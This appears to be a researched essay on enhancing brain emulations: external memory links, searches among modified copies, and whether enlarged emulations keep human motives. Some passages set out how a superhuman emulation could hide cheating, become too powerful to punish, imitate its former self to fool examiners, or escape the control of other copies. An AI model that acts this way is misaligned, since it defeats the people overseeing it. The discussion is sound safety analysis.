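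Finding information probably takes too little time to be the main limit on most intellectual work. Picking one record out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, or four seconds at 10 bits a second. Reading a 3,000-word article at 250 words a minute takes 12 minutes, and working out what it implies may take days. Instant access would save only the four seconds. A comment on the online essay *We have to Upgrade* also puts the bottleneck in the speed of human thought rather than in communication. Running an emulation five times faster would speed up both thought and communication, with communication reaching about 50 bits per second of outside time.

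A link could still help if the attached software did part of the thinking. Benson-Tilsen objects that nobody knows how to write that software. Programmers can make a machine multiply or search, but they don't know which transformations of neural signals would help a mind have better ideas.

To get round this, Sotala and Valpola propose an "exocortex" that would learn its role. They argue that most of the cortex processes information with variations of one general method, which engineers could build into the exocortex. The brain and the exocortex would have to learn to interpret each other's signals, which Sotala and Valpola expect to take at least days and more likely months or years. Their best evidence for a general method is that the auditory cortex of young animals developed visual representations after surgeons rerouted visual signals into it.

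This proposal answers Benson-Tilsen's objection only by giving up much of what makes software attractive. An exocortex that learns as cortex does is close to extra cortex, so it would also need years of experience and risk disturbing old skills. A database offers exact recall immediately, but the brain can't interpret its records until something translates them. The most plausible early gain is therefore a modest one, a store that retrieves relevant documents for the emulation to read in the ordinary way. It would help the economist find the physics, and a wrong match would waste a few seconds instead of creating a false memory.

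### Costs that the evolutionary test misses

External memory easily meets the evolutionary optimality challenge, because no mutation could give an animal a searchable copy of every published book. Four kinds of harm still seem likely.

An emulation could lose skills that it left to software. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than classmates without one, but scored 17 per cent lower in a later exam without chatbots. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. An emulation that let software do all its statistical reasoning might likewise become worse at noticing the software's mistakes. Tests of the connected system would not reveal this, so the operator would have to disconnect the software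 from time to time and test the emulation alone.

False records in an external memory could become false memories. Sotala and Valpola note that people are not aware of where in the brain a memory is stored, so they expect using an exocortex to feel like nothing in particular. That would make it pleasant to use, but the emulation would find its records hard to doubt. If one record in 10,000 were wrong and the exocortex supplied 1,000 a day, the emulation would acquire about 37 false memories a year. An engineer could mark each external record with a faint sound to show its source. But once the emulation had thought about the record, its own synapses would store the content, possibly without the sound, much as people remember a claim and forget where they heard it.

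Tampering is a more serious danger because an attacker could change what an emulation believed without touching its brain. Digital signatures can reveal whether anyone has altered a record since it entered the store, but not whether the record was true when it entered. A direct link that can write to neurons is riskier still. If it reached the dopamine neurons, an attacker could make the emulation want something new, and the emulation might then defend that desire as its own. Blocking writes to the circuits that compute drives and rewards would be safer, as would letting the emulation inspect documents before their contents reached its memory.

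Decisions could also pass to the software without anyone intending it. If a program proposed a plan that took 36,000 bits to specify, the emulation would need an hour to take it in at 10 bits a second. If it had to approve a hundred such plans a day, it would have to trust most of them without reading them in full.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, expresses this as a limit. Let Φ be the brain's processing capacity, I the flow of information between the brain and the machine, and g the amount of processing the person can do in order to give valid consent. The brain has to handle everything that passes between them, so I cannot exceed Φ, and

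g(Φ, I) ≤ g(Φ, Φ)

A more powerful machine does not raise this ceiling. This result follows almost directly from Kitamura's assumption that whatever makes consent valid must happen in the person's own brain, so anyone who thinks a well-integrated machine could become part of the person will not accept it. The ceiling is also less rigid for an emulation, because an engineer could raise Φ by adding cortex. Until adding cortex worked, the operator could have the software prepare only as many decisions as the emulation had time to examine.

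## Searching for improvements by testing modified copies

An engineer has to know at least roughly what a part of the brain does to add cortex or adjust dopamine. Searching for improvements takes much less understanding. The engineer saves the emulation, makes 100 copies, randomly changes some settings in each, tests them all and starts the next round from the copy with the best score. The method resembles selectively breeding flies for learning ability, but a round could take hours instead of a generation.

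In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Anna Salamon conceded that the brain looks like "spaghetti code" but reasoned that "if evolution can try variations, so can we". An operator could vary an emulation's education as well as its biology, then copy whatever worked onto every available computer. Benson-Tilsen's *overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* adds that computers can repeat a run exactly and test single changes side by side.

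### What a search could find that evolution missed

Natural selection has trouble with improvements that need several changes at once, because each change usually has to spread on its own. In Benna and Fusi's model of memory, for example, a mutation that sped up the strengthening of synapses but not their weakening would do harm. An engineer can speed up both in the same copy, reverse a change that goes wrong, and select for skills that never affected how many children people had, such as proving theorems.

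But there are far too many combinations to try them all. If an emulation has 1,000 settings and each can go up or down, there are 2,000 single changes, about 2 million pairs and 1.3 billion triples. Random combinations are also more likely to do harm, as a model that Ronald Fisher published in 1930 helps to explain. Suppose n traits matter, the brain is a distance d from the best combination of them, and a random change moves it a distance r. The chance of an improvement is about

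P = 1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. With 100 traits, a change one tenth the size of d helps about 31 per cent of the time. Twenty-five such changes in random directions typically add up to one half the size of d, which helps only 0.6 per cent of the time. Trying many changes together is therefore useful mainly when the engineer has a reason to combine those particular ones, and that takes some understanding.

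### Hanson's doubts and Mennen's reply

Hanson expects few gains from altering emulations. In *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016), he compares the brain to decades-old financial software that survives only as machine instructions, without the readable text its programmers wrote. He argues that nobody knows whether brains are any more modular than typical software. *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016*, a set of notes published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, records his view that a mind with more modules gains less from improving any one of them. If a task divides its time equally among 100 modules, making one of them infinitely fast saves only 1 per cent of the time. He thinks complex systems mostly improve through many small changes.

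Hanson allows only "a limited set of tweaks", but this leaves some room for improvement, since he also describes a time when 1,000 useful ones are available. If each raised productivity by 0.1 per cent and their effects multiplied, productivity would be 1.001^1000, or about 2.7, times its original level. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), he treats an emulation as a black box that nobody can split or merge, but only for an early era.

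Alex Mennen argued in 2016 that an evolutionary search would probably work. People can function after large brain injuries, so many altered brains should still work, and some should work better. Mennen still expects the average change to do harm.

Brains tolerate a lot of damage. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe seizures, and many of these children can walk and talk afterwards. But whether a person seems to function normally depends on which abilities one tests. In 1953 William Scoville removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, who had epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but his IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 after it, so a search that selected copies by IQ would have kept that change.

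Yeast in a rich broth can survive the loss of any one of about four fifths of its genes. But when Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues (2008) took yeast strains that were each missing one gene and grew them in hundreds of other conditions, 97 per cent of the deletions affected growth in at least one condition. Similarly, an emulation that seems unharmed by a change may not have been tested in the conditions where the change matters.

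Brains also evolved to survive the kinds of damage animals suffer, such as a blow to one part of the head. They had less need to survive the same change to every synapse, such as a general rise in excitation, which could cause seizures. So although tolerance of injury is good evidence that a search would produce many modified copies that work, it does little to show that any would work better than the original.

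Random changes to artificial networks seem at first to support Mennen. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random numbers to all the connection strengths of trained language models. In larger models, a greater share of these changes improved performance on a task. They then made up to 5,000 altered versions, kept the best 50 and chose each answer by a vote among them. On an arithmetic puzzle, one model's accuracy rose from 10.8 to 63.6 per cent, though part of the benefit on such tests came from better formatting of the answers.

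Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, got similar gains without changing the network. They gave each copy a fixed random preference for some output words over others, selected the best copies and let them vote. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, compared with 74.7 per cent for altered networks. With strong models, a vote among ordinary runs of the original often did about as well as the altered networks. The gains from altering networks therefore don't prove that better networks exist close to the original, though they may.

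Voting might help emulations too, and it would not require altering a brain. If 51 unmodified copies each had an independent 60 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, the majority would be right about 93 per cent of the time. The real gain would be smaller because copies of one person would share many mistakes.

Carl Shulman, who worked with Salamon, thought that emulated researchers could keep improvements coming even as they became harder to find. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, he describes a project with h units of hardware, each able to run e researchers. Its stock of knowledge, s, grows at the rate

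ds/dt = he

Knowledge doubles at regular intervals if e rises in proportion to s, but each doubling takes longer than the last if e rises only with √s. Shulman was mainly discussing ways to make emulations cheaper to run. A search for smarter ones would also need hardware for its test copies, leaving less for the researchers.

### Most of the winner's lead is luck

Suppose an engineer tests 100 variants. Their true effects on the score average zero, with a standard deviation, τ, of 1 point. The test adds random noise with a standard deviation, σ, of 3 points. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of

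√(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.16 points

The best of 100 results is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the winner appears to gain about 7.9 points. But true differences account for only 1 of the 10 units of variance (1² + 3²), so on average only a tenth of that gain, about 0.8 points, is real.

If the average change does harm, the winner may be worse than the original. With an average effect of μ, the winner's expected true gain is

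μ + z · τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

where z is about 2.5 for 100 variants and 3.9 for 10,000. If the average change costs 1 point, the winner still appears to gain 6.9 points but truly loses 0.2.

| Search | Tests needed | True gain if the average change does nothing | True gain if the average change costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 variants, one test each | 100 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 10,000 variants, one test each | 10,000 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
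| 100 variants, nine tests each | 900 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 variants with half the spread of effects, one test each | 100 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

Testing each variant nine times cuts the noise from 3 points to 1, which helps more than making 100 times as many variants.

The last row shows a weakness in the argument from brain injuries. If a brain is robust to most changes, helpful changes will also have less effect on it. Halving the spread of effects cuts the best copy's gain by about three quarters. But robustness should also make the average change less harmful, so it could help or hinder a search overall.

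Small improvements are particularly hard to confirm. For an effect of 0.1 points to stand out from the noise by two standard errors, the engineer needs

(2 × 3 / 0.1)² = 3,600 tests

If Hanson is right that most progress comes from many small changes, recognizing improvements may be harder than producing them. Natural selection can favour tiny advantages because it effectively tests them over thousands of lives.

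### Starting every copy from the same state

An engineer can reduce the noise by loading all 100 variants from the same saved state and giving them the same questions. The variants then start with the same memories, mood and level of rest. Any luck they share raises or lowers all the scores together, so it does not affect the ranking. If shared luck makes up 8 of the 9 units of noise variance, the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the winner's true gain rises from 0.8 points to 1.8 without extra tests.

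The copies do not stay matched for long, however. In 2010 Michael London and colleagues estimated that one extra spike in a neuron in a rat's cortex causes about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to. Even a trivial change could soon make two copies think differently, and one might find the answer first by chance. The engineer would still have to repeat the test and average the results. Repetition works better on an emulation than on a person, because a freshly loaded copy remembers nothing of earlier attempts and can't improve through practice.

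Testing from a single starting state could also give misleading results. A variant might score best because it suits a rested, calm mind, then do badly when the emulation is tired or upset. The engineer should save the emulation in several conditions and test the variants from each.

Saved states do little to reduce the cost of testing for slow effects. If a change erodes old memories so gradually that the loss becomes noticeable only after six months of the emulation's own time, every variant has to run for those six months. The H100 design at its top speed costs $8,000 per hour of emulated time, so a one-hour test of 100 variants costs $800,000 and a six-month test costs about $3.5 billion. The copies' lives would also diverge over six months, so chance would account for more of the differences between them and engineers would need to repeat the expensive test more times. Engineers would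 therefore be strongly tempted to select variants using short tests.

### Harm the score leaves out

Natural selection depends on all of a mutation's effects on survival and reproduction. If a mutation improves memory but makes an animal careless about predators, the carelessness makes the mutation less likely to spread. A search that selects copies by exam score keeps a change that raises the score even if it damages abilities the exam doesn't test. If the evolutionary argument is right, many of the selected changes will have drawbacks of this kind, as extra NR2B did in mice.

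Suppose each variant also changes an unmeasured function, and these changes have the same spread of 1 point and a correlation of −0.5 with the variant's true effect on the score. When the test noise is 3 points, the winner gains 0.8 points on the score and loses 0.4 on the other function. Reducing the noise to 1 point raises the gain to 1.8 and the loss to 0.9. If this pattern held for ten rounds, the emulation would gain about 18 points on the score and lose about 9 on the other function. A more accurate test of one ability therefore also selects more strongly for harm to functions that trade off against it. Even with no correlation, the winner would on average have the same harm to the other function as the average variant.

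Artificial networks show similar losses. Gan and Isola found that the changes that most improved one task tended to make the model worse at others. In one of Dufour and colleagues' tests, on classifying chemical reactions, the versions with random word preferences scored 42.7 per cent and the altered networks 39.4. The former scored higher because they chose the most common class more often. On a measure that gives every class equal weight, they scored 26.7 per cent and the altered networks 29.7.

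*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) examines a method that repeatedly moves a model towards its best-scoring random variants. The method matched a standard training technique on the target task, but the model got steadily worse at a skill it already had. The method also moved the model's connection strengths about 1,000 times as far from their starting values as the standard technique did. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports similar losses in AI agents that revise their own memories, skills and procedures, and criticizes earlier work for measuring progress only on new tasks.

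An engineer could require every winning copy to do at least as well as the original on a broad set of other tests, and could keep some tests out of the selection. This would catch many losses of skill. Changes in judgement and values are harder to test, and a search for intelligence alone could select a brain with impaired judgement. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man known as EVR, who still scored well above average on intelligence tests after surgeons removed a tumour and part of his frontal lobes, but who lost his savings in a bad business venture and whose marriage broke down.

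Mennen expects selection for intelligence to change values for much the same reason. Nobody knows which settings support an emulation's values, so a search could change them by accident. Mennen suggests either leaving long gaps between rounds, so that the improved emulations can work out how to make the next round safer, or stopping after a modest gain. Someone could also change values on purpose. In Extropy, Hanson warned that crude modifications, combined with repeated runs from identical starting points, could change values quickly.

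A search would also create many copies that suffer from the changes made to them. Mennen points out that the emulations willing to run such a search on themselves would be those least horrified by this, and they may not be the most likely to notice when their values begin to change.

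## Whether a scaled-up human brain would keep human motives

Many people who take these dangers seriously still think an enlarged human brain would be safer than an AI built from scratch, because it would start out caring about what people care about.

### Reasons to expect human motives

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of ways brain research might make AI safer, lists three advantages of brain emulation that Bostrom gave in *Superintelligence*. First, people have long experience of understanding one another, so people and emulations should be able to predict each other. Second, an emulation should inherit human values. Third, scanning a brain takes huge investments in equipment, so the world would probably see emulations coming and could prepare, whereas a single insight might suddenly make another kind of AI much more powerful.

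Most importantly, an emulation would inherit the values of the person it copies. Programmers who build an AI from scratch have to find a way to make it care about people, but nobody would have to define kindness for the emulation of a kind person. Defenders of this approach see it as proof that a powerful mind can share a weaker one's values, since few of us would expect a faster copy of ourselves to want us dead. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that AI based on emulation would arguably be safer than today's systems because it would think more like people. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a proposal to make a safe outcome even more likely by emulating particularly moral people.

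Natural differences in brain size are also reassuring. A brain 20 per cent larger than average is 50 per cent larger than one 20 per cent smaller than average, yet people with brains of these sizes have recognizably the same motives. More intelligent people also don't seem to be more ruthless. In 2013 Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues pooled 48 samples and found no consistent link between intelligence and narcissism, psychopathy or a willingness to manipulate others.

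*Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) describes emotional systems that all mammals share, including those for care, play and sexual desire. They depend on "a few ounces of brain tissue" that evolved long before the human cortex. Our cortex has about a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's, yet both species look after their young, play and seek company. Similar drives can evidently work with cortexes of very different sizes. But evolution could adjust the drives as the cortex grew, so the comparison may not hold if an engineer adds cortex without adjusting them.

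### What would train a larger cortex

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has a theory of how drives and cortex interact. *Two subsystems*, part of his series on brain-like AI, divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its output is useless at first and improves with experience. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified instincts and sends the learning system rewards and other training signals. A squirrel's cortex and a person's may learn in much the same way, but their steering systems reward the squirrel for burying nuts and the person for winning respect.

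Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls the idea a "remarkable synthesis" and adds that evolution may have built many separate training signals for different parts of the cortex. If so, new neurons in the auditory cortex and new neurons in the prefrontal cortex might be trained toward different goals.

Suppose an engineer doubles an emulation's cortex by duplicating its neurons, without changing the steering system. The copies have the same connections as the originals, so hunger, pain and the pleasure of company still reach the whole cortex, and the emulation's motives should be the same at first.

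Even so, this would be a big change by evolutionary standards. According to figures Byrnes cites, the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 87 per cent of the brain in people and 79 per cent in chimpanzees. That makes it 6.7 times as large as the rest of the brain in people and 3.8 times in chimpanzees. Doubling it in a person would raise the ratio to 13.4, a larger proportional increase than the one from chimpanzees to people. Our ancestors' increase took millions of years, and their steering systems also evolved during that time.

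Trouble could begin when the enlarged cortex forms new concepts. Byrnes argues that the steering system has no direct access to concepts such as debt or popularity, because the cortex learns them from scratch and the genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent them. The steering system relies on its own simpler senses. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit detects a dark shape expanding overhead and makes the animal run, which protects it from birds. A similar mechanism seems to draw human newborns' attention to faces.

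An abstract goal must therefore get its appeal indirectly, by leading to something that the steering system can detect. Someone who gives to charity and sees a grateful face receives a reward, so the idea of giving keeps its appeal. As in the example of the losing bet, each outcome closes part of the gap between the value a person has learned and the reward they receive, so the value of an idea that never leads to reward shrinks towards zero. If each occasion closes 5 per cent of the gap, only about 8 per cent of the value is left after 50 unrewarded occasions. An enlarged emulation that spent years on plans to help millions of people it never met might slowly stop caring about them. Real motives are more robust than this because one valued idea can support another, but they can still fade in this way.

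Human sympathy already fails in this way. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people $5 and asked for donations to fight hunger in Africa. People who read about one hungry girl gave $2.38 on average, and people who read statistics about millions gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have weakened the effect of the girl's story. A mind much better than ours at statistics would not necessarily feel more for the people they describe.

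In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes asks what would happen if programmers gave such drives to a far more capable AI. One danger is that it would care about the wrong things. People have innate ways of recognizing one another from faces, voices, movement and touch. These reliably lead us to care about our families and not about bacteria, but people disagree about whether flies deserve concern. An enlarged emulation might see ordinary people as too slow and simple to deserve much sympathy, or it might work for the welfare of things that have no feelings.

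Making a mind stronger could also upset the balance between its drives. Sympathy alone is a desire for other people to feel good, and someone with enough power could satisfy it by keeping everyone permanently drugged. Byrnes thinks the desire for approval prevents this in humans, because it leads people to take pride in being honest and respecting other people's choices. But a cleverer mind would be better at getting the outcomes it wants, and Byrnes worries that, in the long run, desires about outcomes could overwhelm pride in behaving well.

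An emulation would have an advantage over an AI with copied drives because it would begin with an adult's memories and habits. In *Two paths forward*, a later part of the series, Byrnes says it is a mistake to think that raising an AI in a loving family would be enough to make it safe. A good upbringing works only if the right drives are present. The emulation of a decent adult would start with both those drives and the effects of a good upbringing, though its drives would continue to shape what it learned.

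Not everyone accepts the division between learning and steering. *Time, control, and the nervous system* (2025) places each part of the brain on a scale from fixed logic to learning and describes the brainstem as an interface between the two, which suggests the division may not be sharp. A weaker objection is that the division resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory in which evolution added a thinking brain on top of an emotional one and a reptilian one. Byrnes replies that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both the learning and steering systems, so his account doesn't depend on one being newer.

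The hypothalamus can learn too, at least in mice. Stefanos Stagkourakis and colleagues reported in 2020 that male mice became more aggressive after winning a series of fights, and that certain synapses in their hypothalamus had become stronger. An enhanced emulation might win nearly every argument and contest it entered. If the human hypothalamus works like that of mice, this success could alter the emulation's drives even if no engineer modified them.

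### Intelligence and cooperation

There is some direct evidence that intelligence makes people more cooperative. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) tested volunteers' reasoning and then, without telling them, put high scorers and low scorers in separate groups. Pairs within each group played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but either can do better in a given round by cheating. After each round, the same pair had a 75 per cent chance of playing another.

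Both groups cooperated about equally at first. With experience, the high scorers began cooperating almost all the time, while the low scorers cooperated less. When the researchers made another round less likely, the difference between the groups disappeared. The high scorers therefore seem to have cooperated because they understood that it benefited them, and they may have been no kinder than anyone else.

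A simple version of the game shows why this matters for an emulation. Suppose each player gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, and a player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 5. Cheating once gains 2 points. If the partner notices and stops cooperating for good, the cheat loses 2 points in every later round. Let δ be the chance of another round and q the chance that the partner notices and can retaliate. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so the expected loss is

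2q · δ/(1 − δ)

If δ is 0.75, there are three later rounds on average and the expected loss is 6q. Cheating then brings a net gain on average if q is below one third.

In the experiment, players always found out what their partner had done. An emulation much cleverer than the people around it could hide its cheating or become too powerful to punish, and either would push q towards zero. The reasoning that led the students to cooperate would then favour cheating. The experiment is good evidence that intelligence helps people of similar power to cooperate, but very weak evidence about how a superhuman mind would treat humans.

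Byrnes frames this as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist suspects that people are honest largely because they can imagine getting caught, and that they would stop being honest if they could no longer imagine it. The optimist replies that people also behave well out of pride. They may want to be worthy of Jesus, or even of a cartoon character, whose approval nobody can win by deception. The optimist adds that Lee Kuan Yew had great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble. The pessimist thinks that even pride needs occasional contact with people who can object. Byrnes went back and forth on this for a long time, and the human evidence can't settle it because no human has ever been so far beyond everyone else's reach.

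### Why motives might drift

Benson-Tilsen considers value drift a much greater danger for emulations than for people made more intelligent by genetic changes. The structures beneath the cortex have a particularly large influence on values, and they are more varied than the cortex. Understanding one patch of cortex helps a modeller understand the others, but understanding the cells that produce thirst reveals little about those that produce affection. Modellers who lacked data on these structures would probably fill the gaps with whatever made the emulation work, and tests of ability would not reveal errors in its drives. Enlarging the cortex would then produce a more capable mind trained by faulty drives.

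According to *AGI Safety Literature Review*, both Bostrom and Yudkowsky have given reasons to doubt that emulations would be safe. One is that even an accurate emulation of someone who behaves morally in ordinary life might behave worse, because its surroundings and abilities would be very different.

Other sceptics point out that small chemical changes can already alter personality, and argue that a large increase in intelligence, a far bigger intervention, should alter it even more. There is good evidence that small chemical changes have this effect. In 2009 Tony Tang and colleagues compared depressed patients taking paroxetine, a drug that acts on serotonin, with patients taking a placebo. Among patients whose depression had improved equally, those on the drug reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism and 3.5 times as much in extraversion. Molly Crockett and colleagues found in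 2010 that a single dose of a similar drug made healthy volunteers less willing to approve of harming one person to save several others.

A larger gain in intelligence need not do more damage to motives. Paroxetine has little effect on intelligence, yet it can change personality because it acts on serotonin, which influences mood throughout the brain. Learning to read greatly expands a child's abilities but doesn't usually change the child's personality. Which circuits a change affects and how much the mind will relearn afterwards are therefore better guides to the danger than the size of the gain.

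Defenders of emulation reply that value drift is a normal part of life and that most people are happy with how their values have changed. Their happiness is less reassuring than it sounds, because people judge the change by the values they ended up with. Someone who had become greedy, for example, might well think their younger self was naive.

### Compared with what, how large and for whom?

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* finds flaws in all three of Bostrom's advantages. People might not be able to predict an emulation that thinks much faster than they do. Human values include aggression and a desire for power. And crude emulations might help to build better ones, so progress could be faster than expected. But the survey points out that emulations only need to be safer than other routes to powerful AI to be an improvement.

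That is a low standard. An emulation project that cut the risk of catastrophe from 30 per cent to 20 per cent would meet it, but few people would call the result safe. The comparison also depends on timing. The survey cites a workshop that judged emulation potentially the most valuable contribution neuroscience could make to AI safety, but also the least feasible. By the time anyone can emulate a human, AI may be much safer than it is now, or may already have done the harm that emulations were supposed to prevent.

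Anyone who could run an enlarged emulation could also run an unmodified one, which would almost certainly be safer. Enlargement is therefore justified only for work that ordinary emulations could not do, even with more time or more copies.

The size of the enhancement matters just as much, since the reassuring evidence about motives comes from brains within the normal range. The number of emulations also matters. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of developing dangerous motives, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one in a group of 50 did. Some defenders of emulation would emulate many different people, so that the decent majority could restrain the rest. This might work if they all had similar abilities, but one far more enhanced than the others could escape their control. Fifty copies of one person would be a poor safeguard, because they would all have the same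 weaknesses.

It also matters whose safety is in question. An emulation could keep all its human motives and still endanger everyone else, since plenty of people have been cruel when nobody could stop them. A completely loyal emulation would be safe for its operator but might be dangerous for the operator's rivals. The emulation itself would be vulnerable to whoever controlled its hardware. An operator might see it as an improvement if the emulation lost its desire to rest or to refuse an order.

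### Which enhancements affect motives most directly

This table orders the possible enhancements by how directly they would affect motives, from least to most. The order is a judgement based on how each would work, since nobody has tried any of them on a human emulation.

| Enhancement | Effect on the drives | Effect on learned values |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use of software through simulated senses | None | Similar to the effect of reading widely |
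| Higher speed | None, if everything speeds up equally | Decades of unusual experience pass in a few years |
| Larger working memory | Probably little, if the dopamine signals that control it stay normal | Longer and more elaborate plans, including plans to get round a rule |
| More cortex | The same drives have to train a larger cortex with unfamiliar concepts | New neurons learn what to want as well as what is true |
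| Higher plasticity | The same drives change the cortex faster | Old attachments and principles may weaken |
| A link that writes to neurons | None, if engineers keep it away from the drive circuits | False memories could change opinions of people and causes |
| More dopamine or noradrenaline | Rewards and disappointments teach the wrong amount | New compulsions, as some patients on dopamine agonists develop |
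| Unrestricted search among random variants | The drives themselves may change | Almost anything that does not lower the test score |

Enhancements that affect the drives indirectly can do more harm than those that act on them directly. A brief increase in dopamine during a single task might be less harmful than 300 subjective years of loneliness in an emulation run at high speed. But the effects of acting directly on the drives may appear before anyone has time to notice a gradual change.

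Engineers could make several of these enhancements affect motives less directly by limiting where they apply. A search could leave the hypothalamus, the brainstem and the dopamine neurons unchanged in every variant. Extra cortex could go first to areas that handle shapes or sounds, and only later, if at all, to the prefrontal areas that people use to judge one another. An emulation with a larger visual cortex would probably be less useful than one with a larger prefrontal cortex, but engineers could use it to learn how an adult brain adapts to new tissue before they risked changing its character.

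## When an enhanced emulation becomes brain-like AI

An engineer could leave an emulation's drives alone and still change the rest of its brain so much that people would disagree about whether it was a human mind. This matters for safety because the main reason to trust an emulation is that it is human.

### Four tests

Suppose an operator enlarges the cortex of an emulated 40-year-old from 16 billion neurons to 160 billion by duplicating existing neurons in small steps. The copies take on new roles through learning. By the end, most of the knowledge stored in the cortex comes from experience after the scan.

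One test is to count the original parts. The original neurons make up 10 per cent of those in the cortex but 37 per cent of those in the whole brain, because the 70 billion outside the cortex haven't changed. If each neuron is equally likely to receive its input from any of the ten versions of another neuron, only 1 per cent of the cortical connections join two originals. The count is somewhat arbitrary, though, since a new duplicate consists of the same stored numbers as the original.

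Another test is whether an unbroken chain of causes links the enlarged mind to the person. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines replacing 1 per cent of a man's brain each month with circuits that work in exactly the same way. After 100 months, none of the original brain is left, but it is hard to say which month could have killed him. Chalmers thinks the man survives. He also thinks it reasonable to say that a person survives a complete change of mental architecture if the components change one at a time and each stage is psychologically continuous with the one before.

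The enlarged emulation could pass this test. If its cortex grew by 1 per cent a month, it would become ten times as large in

ln 10 / ln 1.01 ≈ 231 months

or about 19 years of its own time, and no single month would make much difference. But small steps can add up to any change at all. Chalmers considers the alternative view that survival comes in degrees, though he finds it counterintuitive. If each month preserved 99 per cent of the person, 231 months would preserve about 10 per cent.

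Philosophers disagree even about simpler cases. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, cited by Chalmers, 38 per cent leaned towards saying that a person survives if a machine destroys them and builds an exact copy from new matter, while 31 per cent leaned towards saying that the person dies. Even if they agreed, survival would be a poor guide to safety, because an honest official can gradually become a tyrant and still be the same person.

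A test of behaviour and motives is more relevant to safety. Friends and psychologists could talk to the enlarged emulation and watch how it treated people. It would probably pass at first, since its drives would be the same as before. But examiners can't observe motives directly, and an emulation much cleverer than they are could imitate its former self. A system doesn't have to be a person to imitate one. Stanford's planned digital twin might one day answer some questions as people do, although The Transmitter reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful.

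The remaining test is whether knowledge of human psychology still predicts what the emulation does. Examiners would write down forecasts before putting it in an unfamiliar situation, such as a chance to hide a mistake nobody else had noticed. They would do the same for a copy saved before the enlargement. If they were right 80 per cent of the time about the old copy and 70 per cent about the enlarged one, they would need about 150 forecasts for each to distinguish this difference from chance. The forecasts should concern what the emulation wants rather than how it solves problems, just as a beginner can predict that a chess champion will try to win without being able to predict the champion's next move.

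| Test | Result for the enlarged emulation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of original parts | Low: 10 per cent of cortical neurons and 1 per cent of cortical connections | The answer depends on what one counts |
| Unbroken causal history | Passes if every step is small | Small steps can lead anywhere |
| Human-like behaviour and motives | Probably passes at first | A clever mind can act a part |
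| Predictable from human psychology | Unknown until someone makes the forecasts | The most dangerous situations are hard to stage |

For safety, predictability matters most. An operator who hopes to earn an emulation's loyalty by treating it fairly is relying on it to respond as a person would. A predictable mind is not necessarily a good one. Psychology might correctly predict that someone with unlimited power would abuse it, but an operator who can predict this can withhold the power. The share of original parts and the causal history matter for other questions, such as whether the emulation still owns the original person's house.

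### Neuromorphic AI

Engineers could also build neuromorphic AI, an artificial system that uses brain mechanisms but is not based on a particular person. ("Neuromorphic" also describes chips with neuron-like circuits, which need not learn as a brain does.) A programmer might copy the cortex's learning rules, start with random connections and reward the system for making money. It could become very capable, but it would lack an adult's memories and habits and the innate drives that the steering system supplies in people.

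Mennen thinks this would probably be very unsafe. Nobody could write an explicit goal into such a system or prove mathematically how it would behave, and unlike an emulation, it would not begin with human goals. He suggested in 2016 that it might therefore be better to improve brain scanning than to improve models of neurons. An emulation needs both, but he thought scans alone would be less useful than neuron models for building neuromorphic AI. A critic replied that programmers could train artificial networks to imitate recorded brain activity, and would have years of such recordings before anyone completed a human emulation. Mennen accepted that this was possible.

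Part of Mennen's argument now applies to AI in general, because today's leading models are also trained networks, and nobody can prove in advance how they will behave. But they are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they absorb a lot of information about what people value. A neuromorphic AI that learned only by trial and error might lack that information.

Investors are already funding work in this direction. Flourish, which develops brain-inspired AI, has raised $500 million, as Deutscher reports in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). It plans to study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that may be basic units of processing, in its own laboratory. It says it aims to cut AI's power use more than tenfold, and it hopes for a breakthrough within five years. It also plans to release a model that keeps learning while people use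 it.

### Partial brain emulations

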